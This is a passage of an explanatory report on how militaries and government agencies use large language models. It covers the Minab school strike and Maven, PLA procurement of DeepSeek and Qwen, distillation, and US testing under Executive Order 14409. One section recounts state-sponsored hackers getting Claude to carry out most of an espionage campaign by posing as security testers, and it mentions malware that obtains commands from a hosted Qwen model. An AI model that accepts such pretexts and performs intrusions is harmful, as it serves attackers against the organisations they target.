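KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to two people briefed on the preliminary findings who spoke to CNN. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The Decoder relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times. CNN also reported, in a story carried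 by the television station KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

All of these failures could have happened without AI. Albergotti's sources made the same point in March, blaming the people who had compiled the target lists over many years. They thought software might have prevented the strike, since a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school.

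Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had concluded over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with faulty intelligence and dated imagery. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's account. Officials also blamed cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians, and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

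Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with the reported finding, because if Maven was never meant to check for stale intelligence, staff who relied on it for that check left the check undone. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies.

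Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system picked the school. The reported finding is about how people used Maven, and it doesn't identify any error by Claude. It is also second-hand, from officials describing an unpublished report. A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council published its own conclusions, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. That finding concerns the legality of the strikes and does not establish what role AI played.

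The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could settle more of this. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the Pentagon to ask what formal procedures analysts have for raising doubts about a target (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

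By October, officials were saying that the investigation into the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain language meant to force disclosure.

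### Why states want models that are good at cyber operations

Governments want LLMs for cyber operations because much of the work is reading code. Some software mistakes let intruders in. Defenders look for these mistakes to fix them, while an intelligence agency may look for them to enter a foreign network. The search is much the same in both cases, so a model that helps with one will usually help with the other.

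In cyber operations, the first state with a more capable model can find and repair flaws in its own systems and exploit those in other people's before they catch up. Being early matters because a flaw loses most of its use to an intruder once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Experts who can find and exploit flaws are scarce, and a model can examine far more code than they can. States have reason to want a frontier model in particular, since the hardest flaws to find are the ones that older tools and earlier models missed.

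The National Security Agency has reportedly begun to use Mythos, a model that Anthropic deployed for defensive cybersecurity. The agency helps secure American systems and also spies on foreign ones. A rival government can't tell which of these the model is used for, so it has reason to prepare for spying.

If developers withhold a cyber-capable model from the public but let government agencies use it, those agencies gain an advantage that a general release would have reduced. A pause on public release, though meant to limit the danger, could therefore make governments more eager for secret access.

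The Pentagon may also use coding agents on Maven's own software. CSIS suggests agents could write and test the code and make it more secure, but neither the government nor its contractors have publicly said they do this. Michael has praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding, which at least suggests interest.

Adversaries can also use commercial models. In September 2026, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. People on both sides of the war had therefore used the same company's model. Anthropic detected and disclosed the Iran-linked use, but it cannot see how the copies on classified networks are used.

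### How long does a person spend on each target?

The Pentagon has not said how long people spent reviewing each target in Iran. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks wrong, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Feldstein calls the time available for review "exceedingly small", but gives no figure.

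Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, which gives 86 seconds each, is a misleading way to estimate review time, because many people can review targets at once and planners had prepared many of the fixed ones long before. If 20 people, the size of the cell in the Army's exercises, worked 12-hour shifts for two days, each of 1,000 targets could get about 29 minutes of one person's time. With 200 people, each could get nearly five hours. Central Command's staffing is not public, so neither figure is an estimate of what happened.

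More time would help only if reviewers had the right information. At Minab, a reviewer with an outdated record and no older images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian deaths, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing tasks. He thinks the most important thing is that somebody checks the results afterwards.

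Outsiders can't do that checking because Maven runs on classified networks, where they can't see the questions officers asked Claude, the answers, or the records of who approved each strike. The Pentagon has not published how often reviewers reject Maven's suggested targets. That figure would be more informative than the number of minutes. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the suggestions were extremely good or that people were approving them without much scrutiny. Comparing a sample of approved targets with later evidence from the ground could show which.

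## What are China and other military powers doing?

Officials, court records and leaks give outsiders a partial view of how the American military uses large models. Much less evidence of this kind is available for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA does publish thousands of notices inviting companies to bid for work, and its researchers write papers and file patents. These documents are a good guide to what PLA units want from LLMs, and often to whose models they want, but they reveal little about what the PLA uses in operations.

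### What the PLA asks companies to build

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and an LLM to find the requests related to AI, translated them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese. The requests have since gone offline and the study doesn't cite them individually, so anyone who wants to check a particular reading has to ask the researchers.

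The 9,000 requests cover more than generative AI, because CSET included anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, such as robots, virtual-reality equipment and data storage. CSET did not count them by technique because many were too vague to classify. Most of the targeting requests are closer to the original Project Maven than to Claude, since they concern finding and tracking objects, for instance by picking a submarine out of sonar noise or combining satellite images with drone video.

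Some requests clearly involve generative AI. One unit wanted an LLM to collect material from the internet and analyse the people it hoped to influence. Another asked for a deepfake system that could put one person's face on another's body and that included a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. A third wanted an LLM to watch the internet for early signs of an epidemic. Other requests were for translating Ukrainian documents and for several large models to work together on news and government sources.

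The PLA's leaders doubt the judgement of their own officers, which makes decision-support systems particularly attractive to them. Probasco and colleagues therefore expect the PLA to invest in software that recommends a course of action. They also warn that relying on it too much could cause miscalculation in a crisis.

Most budgets were small, and many of the contracts allowed only three to six months. The paper takes this as a sign that the projects were experiments, each with a low expected chance of success. This experimentation also helps explain why a secretive military publishes such specific requests, because it wants bids from commercial firms that have never worked for it.

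### Who wins the contracts

An earlier CSET study of the sellers, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. After counting subsidiaries as part of their parent companies, the researchers focused on the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

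Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners were "nontraditional vendors", which CSET defines as companies that don't report any state ownership. This definition is looser than private ownership, and CSET expects that many of these firms have informal or hidden ties to the state. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010. As a group, they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

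Established defence suppliers still dominate among the biggest winners, with state-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties making up 11 of the 15 organisations with the most awards. The nontraditional vendors averaged about three contracts each, so the PLA is buying from many new firms without yet relying heavily on any one.

The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That average is far below the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier developers, but the Chinese figure excludes all classified purchases. CSET's study reports that awards grew 16% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but its counts for those periods, 1,039 and 1,249, give an increase of 20%.

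### DeepSeek, Qwen and the PLA's choice of models

Both CSET datasets end in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. PLA units soon began to request DeepSeek by name in procurement documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, counts "dozens" of these documents over six months. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose machines run mainly on Huawei processors.

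Reuters could confirm only part of this. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's model family, according to its story in the Taipei Times (2025). It also found evidence that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips. But it could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to the version of the story in BusinessWorld. A dozen is therefore the safer number. Even "dozens" is tiny for a portal that posts about 25,000 notices a day, though presumably few of those concern AI.

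Later notices describe the work in more detail, and McFaul and Bresnick discuss several in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, or to work with propaganda systems. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that could work with DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick were writing in April 2026, before a congressional hearing on export controls, and they argue for tighter controls. They described their full study of the PLA's LLM purchases as forthcoming.

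By 2026 the PLA was asking for more than one family of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report in which two committees of the US House of Representatives listed further notices. An October 2024 notice was for a military office network that would run GLM, a model family from the Beijing company Zhipu. In January 2026 the PLA wanted servers for a command system that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it consulted suppliers on a project to write software and build agents. The project required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models to run without internet access. A July notice concerned medical records.

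The committees also cited a July notice for a cyber range with DeepSeek that used the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Anhui notice used the same phrases, so the two may belong to one project, which a count of published examples could include twice.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. This claim is harder to assess than their other one. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but they didn't say what anyone discussed. Some of the evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders can't see, and the two Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in America.

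The Jamestown Foundation reports that China's police are also piloting DeepSeek to combine case files, write incident reports and analyse surveillance video, but that most applications are at an early stage and officers use the model mainly for drafting and other basic tasks. This pattern resembles the early use of GenAI.mil.

### Why a tender shows intent

A tender comes near the start of a purchase. A unit announces what it wants, companies bid, and the PLA picks a winner. The winner then has to deliver a system, the unit has to test it, and soldiers have to find it useful enough to keep. The public record usually ends when the contract is awarded. Probasco and colleagues say the requests don't show whether anyone produced a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it.

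Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests wouldn't give a success rate. A single project can generate a statement of intent, a request for quotations and an open tender, and the awards dataset is missing documents from the first four months of 2023.

ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil long after it was announced, which shows that announcing a tool doesn't mean a military is using it. Outsiders eventually learned when ChatGPT arrived, but they may never find out if a PLA project runs late or fails.

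Tenders can also understate capability, because classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive systems, don't appear on the public portal. The public notices are good evidence that many PLA units want LLMs, but they set neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the PLA has in service.

There are a few claims of actual use. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the three CSET researchers wrote in Foreign Affairs that PLA personnel already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour. Such simulation doesn't necessarily involve an LLM. The public part of the House committees' report does not identify any live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

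### Intelligence work, and doubts inside the PLA

Chinese researchers have written about intelligence in more detail than any other military use of generative AI. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, draws on PLA newspapers, academic papers, patents and procurement records. Haver concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" adapted both foreign and Chinese LLMs for intelligence tasks, and have "likely" bought generative AI for this work. The evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence includes a contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a model for open-source intelligence (analysis of public material). Haver warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate.

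In October 2024, a research institute of the state arms company Norinco filed a patent for adapting ChatGLM, an ordinary open model by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, to military use. The institute would turn reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical intelligence and public material into nine datasets. From these it would compile example instructions with suitable answers, have military specialists check them, and fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised body of text, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Users would fill in templates giving the model a role, an instruction, some context, the data and the kind of report they wanted.

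China granted the patent in May 2025, but the institute didn't have to build the system to qualify.

In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Researchers at a police university worried that ChatGPT would bring Western values into intelligence work, but Haver points out that a model trained to agree with the Communist Party could make Chinese analysis less objective.

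Opinions on DeepSeek also differ. Its supporters at the National University of Defense Technology say that it needs less computing power than its rivals and would suit drones and ships that lose contact with headquarters. One paper puts it at an eighth of the size of GPT-4, small enough for a drone, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the comparison can't rest on official figures. Experts at an army academy say that R1 is much too large for small autonomous platforms, and that V3, which they call "more compact", sometimes proposed over-aggressive target assignments. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are the same size, so these experts had probably tested a reduced version. Their complaint about target assignments suggests that somebody had tried the model on tactical problems.

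### ChatBIT and what open weights mean for control

In June 2024 researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta. Haver reports that they wanted it to support intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training and command decisions. The researchers wrote that they specialised a model because LLMs made up too much to be used directly for open-source intelligence.

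Reuters brought the paper to wide attention in November 2024. Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its rules. The rules made no practical difference because Meta had released the weights. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, and the developer can't see the requests sent to it, withdraw it or know that it exists.

ChatBIT probably had little military value. Its base model was roughly a year old, and the researchers had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. They claimed it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this. Nobody has shown that the PLA put it into service. The case is important because it shows how easily a few researchers could turn a foreign company's product into a military prototype, against the company's wishes and without its help.

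The PLA no longer needs an American model for this. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. Some Chinese models are themselves derived from American ones. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. "DeepSeek-70B" probably refers to a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model.

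No pause agreement could recall the open-weight models that the PLA has already downloaded, and its contractors could keep adapting them. McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models. A training pause that bound those laboratories would therefore cut off the PLA's supply of new base models, much as an American pause would cut off the Pentagon's.

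### DataExa's military model

DataExa, a company in Xiamen, sells Tianji, the best-described Chinese model made for military customers. It launched the model in 2023. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, published in the newsletter China: Technosphere, lists Tianji's functions as answering military questions, planning missions, allocating forces, optimising operations and compiling intelligence. The newsletter's account seems to rest largely on the company's own material.

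Customers can choose among versions with 7, 14, 72 or more than 130 billion parameters. Alibaba has published open Qwen models in the first three sizes, and Zhipu has published an open model with 130 billion parameters. DataExa may have fine-tuned these models instead of training its own, though the matching sizes don't prove it. The largest version reportedly needs six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. This is plausible because 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the six chips have 384 gigabytes in total.

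The claims about performance are less convincing. A PLA joint command centre supposedly used Tianji to cut the whole sequence of threat assessment, target allocation and damage assessment to eight seconds. A weapon usually takes longer than that to reach its target, and nobody can assess the damage until it does, so the figure must refer to computing time or a simulation. DataExa also says that a theatre command uses the model to organise ammunition transport. The sample questions are more ordinary, and a public chatbot could answer the one about which aircraft an American Nimitz-class carrier has on board.

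A procurement record shows that DataExa supplied a training platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, perhaps the National University of Defense Technology. The company says its customers include most branches of the PLA. In March 2026 it launched MilClaw, a military version of the OpenClaw agent.

### Using American models without permission

Chinese military researchers also use distillation, which doesn't require access to a model's weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a smaller one on its answers. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including a collection from the Jamestown Foundation, and found that military-linked researchers widely use the technique, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

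Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which handles intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. The Pentagon puts copies of commercial models on classified networks for the same reason, but with the developers' cooperation.

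The total of 80 includes different kinds of work. In one paper, researchers shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which may not have involved an American LLM. The two American models that AsiaOne names, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by 2026. The papers show that the method is popular, but not how much capability it transferred. China rejects the American accusations about distillation, which have caused tension ahead of talks on AI between the two governments.

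The clearest known case of direct use is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending they were doing legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also made things up, such as login details that didn't work.

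Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check. But the company could detect the campaign and close the accounts because the hackers were using its servers. Meta could do neither with ChatBIT. A state that wants to avoid detection therefore has a strong reason to run an open model on its own machines, even if a hosted one is better.

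### Israel, Ukraine, Russia and Europe

Israel has used commercial models and has reportedly been training its own. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen to nearly 200 times its earlier level after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Intelligence staff used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems. The next month the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the signals-intelligence agency Unit 8200 was training an LLM on a huge store of intercepted Palestinian conversations. It was unclear whether the model was in service. CSET lists two better-known Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, as decision-support tools, but neither is known to be an LLM.

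Ukraine's Delta, which CSET puts in the same category, gives troops a shared picture of the battlefield. Palantir also supplies Ukraine, and in early 2023 its chief executive, Karp, said the company was responsible for most of the targeting there. Palantir had not yet shown its first LLM product, so his remark isn't evidence about generative AI. The war is a major testing ground for military AI in general, but the public evidence that Ukrainian forces use LLMs in combat is thin.

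The best-documented Russian case is a malicious program that Ukraine's government computer-emergency team reported in July 2025. The program sent written requests to a Qwen model hosted by the American company Hugging Face and ran the commands that came back. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. If that is right, a Russian agency attacked Ukraine with a Chinese model on an American company's service, without needing the agreement of any AI laboratory in Russia, China or the United States.

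European governments have mostly signed contracts with known suppliers. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational command, six months after setting out what it needed. It said that the system included LLMs but didn't name them. Britain announced a partnership with Palantir that September to speed up military planning and targeting. France chose a domestic company, Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the services access to Mistral's models, running on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry gave few details of how they would be used.

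| Who | Supplier or model | Reported use | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, DataExa and others | Intelligence, translation, planning, cyber training, propaganda | Many tenders, patents and papers; strong on intent, weak on fielded use |
| Israel | Microsoft, OpenAI; an in-house model | Transcribing, translating and searching intercepts | Detailed press investigations; status of the in-house model unclear |
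| Ukraine | Defence ministry (Delta), Palantir | Battlefield picture, targeting | Good for AI in general, thin for LLMs |
| Russia | Alibaba's Qwen, through Hugging Face | Generating commands for malicious software | Technical report by an opposing government; attribution of moderate confidence |
| Britain | Palantir | Planning and targeting | Official announcement; no LLM named |
| France | Mistral | General access for the armed forces | Official announcement; few tasks described |
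| NATO | Palantir | Combining intelligence, planning, targeting | Official announcement; includes LLMs, none named |

Except for Mistral's models and Israel's in-house model, all the language models in the table with a named developer are American or Chinese. A training pause that bound American and Chinese laboratories would therefore slow the supply of better models to most of these armed forces, including some whose governments had never agreed to it. The pause would also make Mistral more valuable to any government that wanted to keep improving its models, so France's decision whether to join would matter far more than one would expect from its present share of military AI.

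## How do civilian government agencies use large models?

Civilian agencies mostly buy their models from the same few companies as the armed forces, but they publish far more about how they use them. US civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so outsiders know more about AI in the health department than in the military. The US government also tests some of the models it buys, and in 2026 it began to influence when companies could release them.

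### Counting the uses

Each agency lists the tasks for which it uses or plans to use AI, called "use cases", and sends the list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The combined 2025 inventory has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, 447, followed by NASA with 425.

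Estimates of the growth since 2024 differ because they start from different counts. GovExec reports 105% growth, from 1,757 entries to 3,611 in 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, which matches the consolidated 2024 total of 2,133 given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The 1,757 was probably an earlier, incomplete count, so 69% is the better figure. Even that somewhat overstates the spread of AI, because OMB also clarified what agencies should report. Only 1,818 of the 2025 entries had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

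These totals cover AI of every kind. The best count of generative AI alone comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviewed the inventories of 11 agencies and confirmed with each which entries were generative. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO counted 32 generative uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. AI uses of all kinds rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same period, so generative AI grew from about 6% of the entries to 25% and accounted for almost half of the increase.

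In 84 of the 282 cases, the agency had only written down a need and some requirements, and another 75 were being bought or developed. The remaining 123 may have been in use, apart from a few that had already been retired. About 61% of all the cases were for internal support, such as drafting and summarising. The more specialised ones included a health department project to search publications for polio outbreaks in places previously thought free of the disease.

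GAO's count ends in 2024. For 2025, GovExec found Microsoft's Copilot in 102 entries and Claude in 25, but counts for two products don't give a total for the whole category. The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much people use a model, since a department-wide chatbot counts the same as a small pilot.

Sellers publish figures closer to actual use, though nobody outside the companies has checked them. Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that it has about 500 federal, state and local organisations as customers and that use at federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. It also reports that weekly users of its government product have risen eightfold since February. Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude that month, so the starting point may have been unusually low.

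The inventories are weakest on the uses that could do the most harm. Agencies marked 445 of the 2025 entries as "high-impact", a label for AI that is the main basis for decisions affecting things like people's rights or access to benefits. Agencies must test these systems and assess their effects before deploying them. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Agencies may have done some of this work without recording it, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

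The definition of high-risk AI has also narrowed. Under the Biden administration, AI only had to "significantly influence" an outcome to qualify. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 32 had lost their high-risk status, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

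### ChatGPT for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 under a purchasing programme called OneGov (GSA, 2025). Similar offers followed for Claude, Gemini, Grok and the search tool Perplexity. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many people used the tools.

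A company that sells its product for almost nothing presumably expects to earn the money back later. American procurement rules include a warning to officials about this practice, known as "buying-in." Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, argues that agencies won't see the real costs behind the dollar price until staff have built their work around a tool. Agencies face no technical lock-in, but switching to another chatbot means rebuilding projects and habits. Tillipman wrote in March that agencies will lose their current leverage when their contracts come up for renewal.

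The first renewals partly bear her out. From 1 October 2026 agencies pay for ChatGPT by the token, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, at half the usual rate. The agreement lasts 27 months and has no minimum spend, according to GSA. Anthropic followed on 27 October with 40% off, also with no minimum, as its earlier offer neared the end of an extension, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. So the government kept a discount and the freedom to stop buying, which is more than Tillipman's warning would suggest. But it has gone from a trivial fixed price to a bill that rises with every request, and agents, which may call a model hundreds of times for one task, will push it up. In its buyers' guide, GSA's *Buy SI*, the agency itself warns that usage costs can grow quickly. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term Trump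 has ordered officials to use for AI.)

Anthropic estimates that its new discount will save government $1 billion. If the saving comes entirely from the 40% discount, governments would be buying $2.5 billion of Claude at list prices and paying $1.5 billion for it. This is the seller's forecast, but it gives an idea of how much business a near-free trial can lead to.

Competition still gives agencies some bargaining power. As of late November, an agency could get Gemini for $0.47 until February 2027 and Grok for $0.42 until March. An agency unhappy with what it pays for ChatGPT can try either, at least for a few months. Under a coordinated pause, agencies could still bargain over price and service, but no supplier could promise them a better model.

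### Britain, Shenzhen and Albania

British departments have published better evidence on whether office assistants work. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months. Participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, and ministers quoted that figure widely. The Department for Business and Trade tested Copilot over the same period with 1,000 licences and compared how users and non-users performed set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time people saved made them more productive. Both trials used models that are now two years old, so the spreadsheet result in particular may no longer hold. The gap between what people reported and what the department could measure is a better reason than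 that result to be careful with similar American claims.

Local governments in China began using DeepSeek within weeks of the release of R1. In February 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "digital employees" built on it. The district claimed that they cut the time needed to check official documents, one of the easiest tasks for a model, by 90%, and corrected formatting with more than 95% accuracy. That October, central regulators issued guidelines for agencies to treat models as aids to staff, guard against invented facts and avoid building duplicate systems, which suggests that some agencies had not been doing so. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, Futian can run the model on government servers without having to renew a contract with the developer.

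Albania, with fewer than three million people, depends on foreign suppliers. Its online services portal has an assistant called Diella, which the state developed with Microsoft using OpenAI's technology. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella minister for public procurement, promising tenders free of corruption. The government didn't explain at the time how people would oversee Diella's decisions. The evidence that Diella can judge a tender well is much more limited than Britain's evidence on spreadsheets.

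### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how good models were becoming at finding ways into computer systems. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and design a voluntary scheme around it. The three agencies share this work, although people often describe the order as putting the NSA in charge of voluntary model testing. The NSA's director alone decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA, the president's science adviser and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials.

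A developer that joins the scheme can ask for that decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and nothing in the order lets officials refuse a release.

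The order also directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain covered frontier models where appropriate. Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies, including the NSA, to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

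The government soon added compulsory controls alongside the voluntary scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after officials approved this in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime that Congress never authorised. The Center is a critic of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, reached much the same conclusion in June.

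The order did not create a licence, because the export controls rest on other legal powers. A company deciding whether to volunteer would still be foolish to ignore the controls.

Outsiders can't check how the scheme works in practice. Officials finished it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the scheme covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

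### Customer, tester and regulator

The NSA has a conflict of interest under the order because it must judge fairly whether a model's cyber skills pass a threshold, and it has at least two stakes in the answer. Covered status gives the government early access to a model the agency may want for spying, which is a reason to set the threshold low. The agency may also want a model to stay on the market so that the rest of government can buy it, which is a reason to play down the danger. These incentives oppose each other, so nobody can infer from them which way the NSA's decisions will lean.

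The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres take no money from AI developers, but several depend on Pentagon contracts, so they would be much less independent of the Pentagon than of the developers.

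A good argument for using the NSA anyway is that few civilian bodies know as much about breaking into networks, and that a public test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts the second point but notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Neither measure would reveal an exploit. Without them, outsiders could not tell a biased decision from a sound one, so the absence of known abuses is weak evidence that there are none.

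The obvious civilian alternative, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has been shrinking. Now called CAISSI, it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees some of the government's heaviest users of AI. He also leads the task force that must recommend by early February 2027 how to regulate AI. He wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

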